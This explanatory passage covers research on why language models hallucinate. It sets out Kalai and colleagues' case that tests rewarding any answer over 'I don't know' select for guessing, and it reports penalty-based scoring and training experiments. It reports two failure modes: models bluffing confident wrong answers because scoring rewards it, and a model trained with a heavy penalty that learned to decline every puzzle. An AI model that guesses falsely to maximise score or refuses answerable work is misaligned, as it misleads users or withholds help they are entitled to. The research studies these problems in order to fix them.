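One explanation for confident errors is that tests and training encourage them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess.

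Their later paper compares two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so ranking the models by accuracy alone puts the less trustworthy one first.

Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, propose to tell the model a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

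p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 75% sure breaks even, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, and one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9. For a physicist, the penalty could reflect the cost of being misled. If a right derivation saves a day and a wrong one wastes nine, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

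They want to add these penalties to the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate honesty test would have little influence by comparison. They accept that this approach has limits. People rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, and sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves no room for a derivation that is sound except for one doubtful step.

### Tests of the penalty

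When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question, their four models declined to answer more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but still far too rarely. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, the score for always answering "I don't know". Having each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed raised every model's score under every stated penalty. Under ordinary scoring, with no rule stated, this method lowered accuracy for all four, which supports the claim that current tests discourage developers from adopting it.

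In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found an even weaker response in 11 models tested on school mathematics, medical questions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a sentence in the prompt can't undo training that has rewarded any answer over none.

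They therefore put the penalty into the training. Their small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gained one point for a right answer to a competition mathematics problem, lost a fixed number for a wrong one and got zero for "I don't know". The results show what caution costs:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
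| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | about 34% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed about three-quarters of the errors, but the model lost roughly three right answers for each error it avoided. Whether the larger penalty is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

If the penalty for wrong answers is too high, a model can learn not to answer at all. On a set of logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to say "I don't know" to everything. With a penalty of 1, the model declined mostly on hard puzzles, and asking it again whenever it declined raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. Repeated attempts worked well there because its refusals showed which puzzles to retry.

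Training can also reward accurate statements of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to the usual reward for a right answer. A model that is right 70% of the time then loses 0.21 points on average if it reports 70% confidence, but 0.30 if it reports 100%. They report that this improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas a reward for right answers alone can make calibration worse. In the experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, training with a penalty did better than this kind of method whenever wrong answers counted against the model.

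All these methods depend on the model having some sign that an answer is doubtful. A penalty can stop it from guessing a half-remembered coefficient, but may do nothing about a misreading it makes every time. The 26 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol missed on all four attempts would be a good test. If its confidence on them is as high as on the questions it always gets right, neither a vote nor a penalty will catch those errors, and someone will have to check the answers against the original problem.
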